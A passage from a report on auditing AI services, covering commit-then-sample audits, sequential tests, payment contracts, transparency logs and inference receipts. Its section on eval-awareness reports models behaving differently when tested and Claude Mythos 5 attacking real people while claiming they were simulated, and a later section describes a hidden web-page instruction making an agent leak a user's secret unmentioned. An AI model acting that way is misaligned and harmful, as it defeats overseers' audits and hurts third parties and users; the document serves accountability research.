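- Kang and colleagues' 2022 protocol makes the provider commit to its model before the client reveals the test set. Both sides also put down a deposit, which the provider loses if it can't prove the promised accuracy.
- FairProof gives each customer a certificate about how the model treats people similar to them. It has no shared test set to memorise, but it also guarantees nothing before deployment.
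- OATH checks the queries that real customers send. Its initial audit is still vulnerable if the provider chooses the test data, but the later checks are not.

Even these three certify only the cases they check. None comes with a formal guarantee about the wider population.

### Commit first, then draw the cases

The repair that Luck and colleagues propose depends on doing things in the right order:

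1. The insurer commits to its model.
2. The regulator draws fresh cases at random from the population in the claim, independently of the model and its training data.
3. The insurer runs the committed model on those cases and proves the result.
4. The regulator certifies that commitment if the result meets the threshold.

The sampling rule in the insurer's contract already requires this order. The insurer can still forge its training data, but it no longer knows which cases to memorise.

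Suppose a claim allows an error rate of at most t, and a model passes if its measured error on n cases is at most t + δ, where δ is a safety margin. The security guarantee limits the chance of a wrong result in both directions. A model whose true error is at most t fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ passes with at most about the same probability, however the provider built it. The guarantee also assumes that the provider can't break the commitment or the proof system.

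With 40,000 cases and a margin of 0.01, both probabilities are below 0.1%. But the insurer promised an error of at most 5%, and this rule would pass the model at a measured error of 6%, which guarantees only that the true error is at most 7%. The contract is stricter because the whole confidence interval must fall within the limit. To guarantee 5% with the same margin, the regulator should pass the model only if its measured error is 4% or less. The insurer's reported accuracy of 96% just meets this threshold.

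The repair doesn't cover differential privacy, because that certificate concerns training data, which the provider has to choose. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that the provider could prove it used nobody's data twice. They leave the design to future work.

### How many fresh cases are enough?

These guarantees rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random sample can mislead:

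P(|measured error − true error| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²).

To measure the error to within 0.02 with 99% confidence, the regulator sets the right-hand side to 0.01 and solves for n:

n = ln(2 / 0.01) / (2 × 0.02²) = 5.298 / 0.0008 ≈ 6,622.9.

She needs 6,623 fresh cases. Halving the margin to 0.01 quadruples this to 26,492. The size of the model and the number of customers make no difference.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, but it requires a larger sample. If the regulator could assume that the error is near 4%, the usual normal approximation would give the same margin with about 640 cases, a tenth as many, which matters when each case needs a proof.

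The choice of formula can also determine whether a model passes a fairness test. Luck and colleagues bound each group's approval rate separately and add the two margins. With 20,000 cases per group and 99% confidence, the total margin is 0.0245, so the insurer's measured gap of 0.03 would not rule out a true gap above 0.05. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the groups gives a margin of 0.0163, and the insurer passes. A contract should therefore name the formula as well as the confidence level.

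### Why an audit set wears out

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model that the provider fixed before anyone drew the cases. The insurer sees the cases in the third step above, so if the regulator reused them next year, the insurer could train its next model on them. The data-forging attack would then work as before, however large the sample.

Even if the cases stay secret, the provider learns something from each result. An insurer that fails can change its model, try again and keep whatever passes. With only pass or fail as feedback, twenty rounds could lead it to about a million different models, depending on the results along the way. For the 0.02 margin to hold for all of them with 99% confidence, the audit set needs about 24,000 cases instead of 6,623, which is still far fewer than the 132,000 or so in twenty fresh sets. Publishing exact scores would reveal more, so a set of the same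 size would support fewer rounds.

Keeping the cases secret is therefore worth some effort. An enclave can keep them secret, and so can secure multiparty computation, in which the two sides calculate a result together without showing each other their data. As alternatives, Luck and colleagues mention regularly collecting fresh cases or continuously auditing the decisions of real customers.

### A test that the regulator can read at any moment

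A certificate applies to the population from which the regulator drew her cases. After a flood, customers may file very different insurance claims. She could have the panel review a random sample of new decisions each week, but an ordinary statistical test is designed for only one look at the data. Testing five times as results accumulate raises a 5% false-alarm rate to about 14%, and if she keeps testing indefinitely, she will eventually accuse an honest insurer.

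Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, use a test that remains valid after every case. It works like a series of bets against the provider's claim. The regulator starts with E₀ = 1 and updates it after each reviewed decision:

E_t = E_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t × (s₀ − s_t)).

Here s₀ is the promised accuracy, 0.95, and s_t is 1 if decision t was right and 0 if it was wrong. The stake λ_t sets the size of the bet, and the regulator must choose it before she sees the result. With a stake of 1, each right decision multiplies E by 0.95 and each wrong one by 1.95. Two mistakes in the first ten decisions would bring E to about 2.5.

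If the insurer keeps its promise, the regulator can't expect to profit from these bets. The chance that E ever exceeds 1/α is then at most α, no matter how often she looks or when she stops. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most 1%, she raises the alarm when E passes 100. If accuracy has dropped to 90%, the alarm takes 200 to 250 reviewed decisions on average.

The right stake depends on the size of the drop. If accuracy fell only to 93%, a stake of 1 would be too large, and E would tend to shrink. With a stake of 0.4, the regulator would detect the drop after about 1,250 decisions. The regulator can also adjust the stake as results come in.

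A good record can delay an alarm. After 1,000 decisions at 98% accuracy, E would be so small that a drop to 90% would take about 2,000 more decisions to detect. The regulator could start a new test every quarter, though four tests a year, each allowing a 1% chance of a false alarm, would together allow a chance of up to 4% a year.

### Tying payment to the result

Velasevic and colleagues designed the test for a client that pays for a good model, can't see whether the provider secretly uses a cheaper one, and may leave at any time. The usual payment rules fail because the client can leave. If the client pays for each success but leaves after the first, the provider earns the same with either model. If the client pays only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves after the first failure, the provider earns nothing.

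On a leaderboard of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%. Opus cost about 3.4 times as much. If a client leaves after one success, using Opus would cost the provider about 2.75 times as much and bring in no more money.

The contract that Velasevic and colleagues derive makes one payment at the end. The provider receives it only if its record is at least as probable under the promised model as under the cheaper one. For these two models, that means solving at least 55.5% of the tasks. The payment must be at least

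(what the provider saves by cheating) / (how much cheating lowers its chance of being paid),

for whichever stopping rule makes this figure largest.

This can be expensive. If the client leaves after the first failure, the provider needs two successes before then to get paid, which has a 37% chance with Opus and a 25% chance with Sonnet. To make Opus worthwhile, the payment must be at least 16 times the cost of running Opus on one task, and an honest provider would still go unpaid 63% of the time. A more lenient rule can limit that risk to any chosen α, but requires a larger payment. A client that doesn't know either model's success rate can instead use the betting test with a promised service level.

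Velasevic and colleagues calculated such contracts from leaderboard data but did not test them with real providers. A contract designed to deter the use of one cheaper Claude model also deterred the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard, though their synthetic examples show that this isn't guaranteed. The approach also assumes that the client has enough bargaining power to set the terms. An individual policyholder doesn't, so a regulator would do better to require a deposit that the insurer forfeits if it fails.

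### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, even if the provider did not plan this. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) notes that models often mention that they seem to be in an evaluation, guess its purpose and occasionally behave differently as a result.

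Specification binding doesn't prevent a model from behaving differently in tests and in real use, because the same weights produce both behaviours and the digest matches either way. A proof doesn't prevent it either, since the model really did give those answers. Committing to the model before the audit cases are drawn stops a provider from memorising particular cases, but fresh cases can still look like a test. If the model can tell them apart from real ones, they are effectively a sample from a different population, and Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee about real use. A dishonest provider could deliberately train the model to behave this way, which would be data forging without knowing any audit cases in advance.

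A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to capturing whether the model acts on it. In Anthropic's automated audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators with tools for reading the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema, a pseudonymous author, objects that Anthropic's report gives little indication of how much those choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An auditor would need to know both the size and the direction of the change to correct a score.

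In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line told it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

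Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. The models' guesses about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether they recognise it as a test.

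One result shows better behaviour under test and the other shows worse, so an auditor can't just lower a certified score by a standard amount. She has to measure the gap between test and deployment for the model and the property in the claim.

A verifier should not excuse bad behaviour because the model's reasoning treated the situation as unreal. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a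 failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Sampling real decisions

The most direct remedy is to audit decisions that the model has already made for real customers. If the regulator draws her sample after the decisions are made, the model has no way to detect which ones will be checked. This is fairly easy in the insurer's case. The regulator picks past decisions at random, asks for proof that the committed model made them, and has the review panel judge whether they were right. These cases also come from the population the claim covers, so they reflect any recent changes in what customers file.

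Real traffic is less useful for studying rare dangers. A sample of 6,623 conversations has only about a 6% chance of including something that happens once in 100,000. An auditor usually has to stage a request for help with a serious crime to find out how a model responds to one. She can make it more realistic by building it from real records, and test whether a classifier can tell staged cases from real ones. If the classifier can, the model may be able to as well.

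For more common situations, the auditor can run staged and real cases side by side, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and report the difference along with the score. OpenAI has started tracking this difference for its own models. An outside auditor would need access to customers' conversations, which raises privacy problems. An insurer's regulator may have the legal power to overcome them, but an academic does not. The auditor would also have to draw the sample from a complete list of the model's decisions, which the provider normally holds.

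## Logs that show what was tested, served and changed

To sample the insurer's real decisions, the regulator needs a complete list of them. The insurer keeps that list in a database it controls, so it could delete some decisions, backdate a model update or remove the record of a failed test before the regulator draws her sample.

### What the provider's own log can't prove

The insurer can alter its own log even if every entry is signed, because it holds the signing key and can sign a replacement. If each entry also contains a digest of the previous one, the insurer can remove an entry and recompute every digest after it. The new chain would be as consistent as the old one, so only someone who had kept a digest from the old chain would notice.

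Crosby and Wallach assume in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that nobody trusts the log keeper. The keeper must be able to prove to auditors that a logged event is still present, and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before. A *transparency log* is an append-only record that supports both proofs. The best-known examples list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify how those logs work in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, and point out that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

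### Seven entries and two proofs

Suppose the insurer's log begins like this:

1. The digest of model A.
2. The start of a test on model A.
3. The result: 94%, a fail.
4. The digest of model B.
5. The start of a test on model B.
6. The result: 96%, a pass.
7. The date on which model B went into service.

The log's operator hashes the entries to get h1 to h7 and joins the hashes in pairs, as in the Merkle tree over the model's weights. With seven entries, the top of the tree is

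root = H(h1234 ‖ h567), where h567 = H(h56 ‖ h7).

The operator then signs a *checkpoint*, which consists of the log's name, the number of entries and the root.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. For the failed result, the operator sends the regulator h4, h12 and h567, and she uses them to recompute the signed root as she would to check a block of weights. Each additional hash in a proof doubles the number of entries the log can hold, so 30 hashes are enough for a log of 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, entries. At 32 bytes each, those hashes total 960 bytes.

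A *consistency proof* shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Say the regulator saved the checkpoint from just after the failed test, when the log had three entries and its root was H(h12 ‖ h3). The operator now sends her h3, h4, h12 and h567. She recomputes the old root from h12 and h3, then computes the new root from all four hashes. If both match, the first three entries have not changed. To hide the failed result, the insurer would need a different h3 that still gave the old root, and finding one is impractical. For a log with a billion entries, this proof needs at most 31 hashes.

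In the certificate system, the log operator immediately returns a signed timestamp to whoever submits an entry. If the operator later fails to produce an inclusion proof for that entry, the timestamp is evidence against the operator.

### Two logs that both pass

A dishonest operator could show the regulator the seven entries above and show customers a second log that begins with model B and contains no failed test. Each log would have its own signed checkpoints, and every proof would work. This is called a *split view*. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't detect it, so they treat each log as a trusted third party.

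The regulator and a customer could expose the split by comparing checkpoints. Two signed checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect are evidence of cheating that anyone can verify. But customers rarely exchange checkpoints with regulators, so independent *witnesses* can make the comparison for them. A witness stores the latest checkpoint it has seen from a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and adds its own signature only if the proof is valid. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, that signature means that the checkpoint represents the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen at the stated time.

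One witness's signature is not enough, because the operator might have shown that witness the false version. Suppose there are ten witnesses and everyone requires seven signatures. Any two groups of seven share at least four members. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting versions, so the operator would need at least four dishonest witnesses to get both versions accepted. This works only if the regulator and the customers rely on the same ten witnesses. If they choose separate lists, the operator can show the witnesses on each list a different log.

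Witnesses don't judge a log's entries, so somebody still has to read the insurer's log and notice the failed test. transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains that a witness to a firmware log, for example, can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate. The first significant witness network covered logs such as those for Go packages and Android. Google's own witnesses were still test versions when transparency.dev described them, and a production version was being prepared.

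### What to record

The log field of the insurer's contract calls for a public entry for every test, result and change. In more detail, the insurer would record:

| Event | Contents of the entry | What the insurer could hide without it |
|---|---|---|
| New configuration | One digest covering the weights, precision, prompt, filters and routing | A configuration that nobody has tested |
| Start of a test | Digests of the configuration and the test code; the sampling rule | A test that it abandons when early results look bad |
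| End of a test | Digests of the cases and results; the score, or the reason for stopping | A failed test |
| Change to the service | Old and new digests; the time; the share of traffic affected | A switch to a cheaper model after the test |
| Answers | The root of a tree over the past hour's receipts | Decisions that it wants to keep out of the regulator's sample |

The start entry stops the insurer from running twenty tests and publishing only the best result. If the regulator draws fresh cases only after a start entry appears, every official attempt is on record. The insurer can still run private tests, but a lucky private score doesn't count. The contract should also name a single log. Otherwise the insurer could hire three audit firms, register each firm's test in a different log, and show customers only the log with the best result.

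Logging one root per hour keeps the public log small and individual decisions out of it. The customer's receipt then comes with two short proofs, one connecting it to the hourly root and one connecting that root to the log. The insurer wouldn't have to invent the surrounding system, because Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues set out a published internet standard for logging signed statements in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*.

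### A receipt for each answer

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format for these receipts. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and it expires on 6 January 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. For each request, software in an enclave produces the answer, fills in a receipt with 16 required fields and up to two optional ones, and signs it. A receipt is typically smaller than 1 KB, so receipts for a million decisions would need less than 1 GB.

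The signature proves only that the software wrote those values. Whether an auditor can confirm them depends on the field:

| Field | How an auditor can check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the model's files | Compare it with the contract | Whether the software loaded those files, and in which number format it ran them |
| Digests of the request and response | Recompute them from the customer's copy | Whether the model gave that response to that request |
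| Digest of the attestation document, and the launch digests | Obtain the document, verify it and compare | When the answer was produced, since the document usually dates from start-up |
| Random number from the customer (optional) | Only the person who chose it knows that it was fresh | Freshness, for everyone else |
| Time, sequence number, model name, running time and similar details | No independent check | Whether they are true |

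One of the unverifiable fields, "security mode", can be "production" or "evaluation". Dishonest software can also write "production", so Tsyrulnikov allows verifiers to use the field only to reject receipts marked "evaluation".

The receipt has no separate fields for the system prompt, retrieved documents or sampling settings, though the draft lists them as candidates for a future version. The receipt also leaves out the graphics processor's attestation, which an auditor would have to check separately. The insurer can again include the prompt and filters by building them into the enclave's software image.

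An auditor also has to confirm that the signing key belongs to the attested enclave. Otherwise, someone who stole the key could sign receipts elsewhere and attach the digest of a genuine attestation. The reference software, from Tsyrulnikov's company Cyntrisec, completes this check on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. On Intel's TDX and Google's Confidential Space, the receipt refers to one attestation document, but a different one attests the key. Under the draft's rules, those receipts don't prove that an enclave produced the answer.

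### A worked system for grant applications

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* combines receipts with two kinds of log entry. When the funding agency adopts an evaluation policy, it signs a list of digests for the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and publishes the list in a transparency log. The agency can't later claim that it approved a different configuration.

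Each application then goes through these steps:

1. The agency's intake software records digests of the submitted file and of the cleaned text in a log outside the enclave, along with a report of anything suspicious, such as an invisible instruction to award full marks.
2. The enclave checks that the text it receives matches the second digest.
3. The model evaluates the application. The enclave hashes the full input, including the prompt and rubric, and hashes the output.
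4. The enclave signs a bundle containing all four digests, the launch digest, the attestation, a timestamp from an outside authority and the evaluation.
5. The agency writes the bundle to an append-only log. A human panel makes the funding decision and records it separately.

An applicant who appeals can have an auditor compare the bundle with the published list. The weak points are the steps outside the enclave. The agency runs the intake software, so applicants should hash their own files before submitting them. According to the paper, the agency would also have a conflict of interest if it maintained the list of approved digests, so it would be better for an independent body to maintain it.

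The design is untested, and it doesn't stop the agency from evaluating an application three times, logging the result it likes best and discarding the other two. The remaining bundle would pass every check. This gap matters for any log. To close it, the log would have to issue a number for each application before the evaluation begins, and accept only one result per number.

### Events that never reach the log

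Transparency logs can prove that entries have not changed, but they can't prove that every event has an entry. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system for recording the actions of AI agents. It treats completeness as an assumption about how a company sets up its systems, which cryptography doesn't guarantee. To support that assumption, the system gives only one component the credentials needed to act, so anything that bypasses the recorded path lacks the authority to make changes.

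The insurer could similarly set its payment and letter-writing systems to accept decisions only from the logging component. The decision-making software must not have access to that component's keys or settings, or it could alter or switch off its own log. The arrangement still fails if an administrator can issue a second set of credentials or a clerk can send refusals by hand.

#### Logging before release

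*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system built for AI agents that run in an enclave to protect a user's data but sometimes have to send some of it out, for example in a web search. Before any data leaves, the software sends a record of the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a log in a separate enclave. It releases the data only after the log confirms that it has stored the record.

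In one demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent followed it, and its answer mentioned only the opening hours. The log contained the outgoing request, including the secret, so the user could discover the leak, although the log didn't prevent it.

CORDE also numbers each user's records consecutively so that the user can detect missing ones. To read the records, the user sends a random number, and the log signs that number together with the total, n. The user checks that records 1 to n are all present. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old, lower total. Before sending any data, the user checks that the service writes to the log with the expected public key, to rule out a split view.

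Logging adds little delay. It increased the average time on 723 test tasks from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. Each record took about 43 milliseconds, and the log could handle about 880 records a second. Shiina and colleagues also compared the log with an independent record of 13,402 outgoing requests and found a matching log entry for every request.

If the insurer adapted this design to decisions, no letter could leave the enclave without a log entry. The design doesn't cover a cheaper model running on ordinary servers elsewhere. It also assumes that the provider can't copy the log's enclave or return it to an earlier state. If too many of the log's machines crash at once, the keys are lost and users can no longer verify their old records. An insurer could benefit from such a crash during a dispute, so the contract should count lost records against the insurer, whatever the cause.

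#### Receipts that customers hold

Customers who have receipts can check whether the log includes their decisions. If 1% of customers check at random and the insurer leaves out 200 decisions, the chance that someone notices an omission is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But the insurer might withhold receipts from the customers it considers least likely to ask for one.

The certificate system aims for a stronger remedy, in which browsers refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, so website owners have a reason to log theirs. A regulator could likewise rule that a refusal letter has no effect unless it comes with an inclusion proof. The insurer would then lose money by leaving refusals out of the log. Neither approach would reveal a missing test, because customers don't take part in tests, so the start entries are still necessary.

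#### Sequence numbers

If there are receipts numbered 811 and 813 but no 812, a receipt may be missing. The March 2026 version of Tsyrulnikov's AIR draft recommended checking for such gaps, but the July version describes the numbers as informational only. The numbers restart whenever the software does, and compromised software can write any number. They also can't reveal receipts missing from the end of a sequence, which is why CORDE needs a signed total.

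An outside count is harder to manipulate. The regulator could compare the number of logged decisions with the number of cases in the insurer's accounts, or look for complaints from customers whose cases are missing from the log. For an AI developer with no such records, the network taps in Cankaya's design would serve the same purpose.

### Data swapped before an audit

An auditor may ask an insurer for the model, training data and case file behind a decision made two years earlier. The insurer could instead hand over a better model or a tidier file than the ones it used. In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) point out that even a trusted auditor can't detect the substitution unless she saw the originals.

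The Arc system gives the customer a receipt at the time of the decision, linking the training data, the model, the customer's input and the result. In a later audit, the parties first check that everyone's inputs match the receipt, then compute the answer jointly without revealing their secrets to each other. The protocol can also identify a party that aborts the audit, so an insurer couldn't sabotage it and blame a technical fault.

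An insurer that has deleted the training data can't complete such an audit, so how long it has to keep records matters as much as how it logs them.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* explains that retention periods differ by type of record. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation and certain other documents for ten years. Article 19 requires them to keep the automatic logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Neither article requires anyone to keep the model itself available.

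The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027, so an auditor in December 2026 shouldn't assume that a provider already has to meet them. The insurer in our example may never have to, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not decisions on household-damage cases.

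Six months is also short for an insurance dispute, so the contract should require the insurer to keep its logs for at least as long as a customer can challenge a decision in court.

### Replaying a decision after the model is gone

Providers often retire models before disputes about them are resolved. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* cites a count of 22 retirements at three providers, in which the median model lasted about 16 months and 17 of the 22 lasted less than two years. The retirement date can also depend on the host. Anthropic's own services stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, while Google Cloud scheduled a later shutdown. A log entry should therefore include the model's host as well as its version.

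Rerunning an old case on a replacement model does not reliably show how the original model would have decided it. The paper compares how four models decided whether to approve or refuse each of 50 cases. When the hosting company Groq retired Llama 3.3 70B, it recommended OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as one replacement. The two models disagreed on 19 of the 50 cases, and in 18 of those the newer model refused what the older one had approved. Part of the difference may come from the settings, because the newer model had a higher limit on output length and an explicit reasoning setting. Randomness is unlikely to explain much of it, because when each of the four models ran every case three times, its decision varied in about 2% of cases.

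A customer who complains about an old refusal needs the original model, which is why a copy is kept in escrow. The log can show whether the escrowed copy is the right one, since the copy's digest should match the one on the customer's receipt. A replay also needs the full input, any retrieved documents, and the sampling settings. These can't be recovered from digests, so the insurer has to store the originals too.

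The explanation attached to a decision is even less reproducible than the decision. In the study's two pairs of models, the wording of the stated reasons changed between identical runs in 40% and 24% of cases. If the customer complains about the reasons in the letter, the auditor needs the logged text, because a new run may not reproduce it.

### Keeping stored prompts private

As with commitments, the digest of a response as short as "approve" or "refuse" reveals the response unless the hashed text also includes a random string. Tsyrulnikov suggests adding such a string, called a salt, to each text before hashing it. The customer needs the salt to check the receipt, so the insurer should send it with the decision letter.

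Receipts can reveal information even when the digests don't. They contain times and sequence numbers, and an enclave signs all its receipts with the same key, so anyone who collects them can see how many decisions an office makes and when. Publishing only the hourly roots prevents most of this leakage. The insurer can keep the receipts and full case files in encrypted storage and show individual ones to the regulator.

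Salts also make it easier to keep a permanent log while honoring a customer's request to delete personal data. The insurer can't remove an entry without breaking the consistency proofs, but it can delete the case file, the receipt and the salt. The remaining digest can't then be used to guess what the file contained. After the deletion, nobody can replay the decision unless the customer kept a copy, so an insurer could use privacy as an excuse to delete cases it doesn't want audited. The contract should therefore require the insurer to log each deletion and who requested it.
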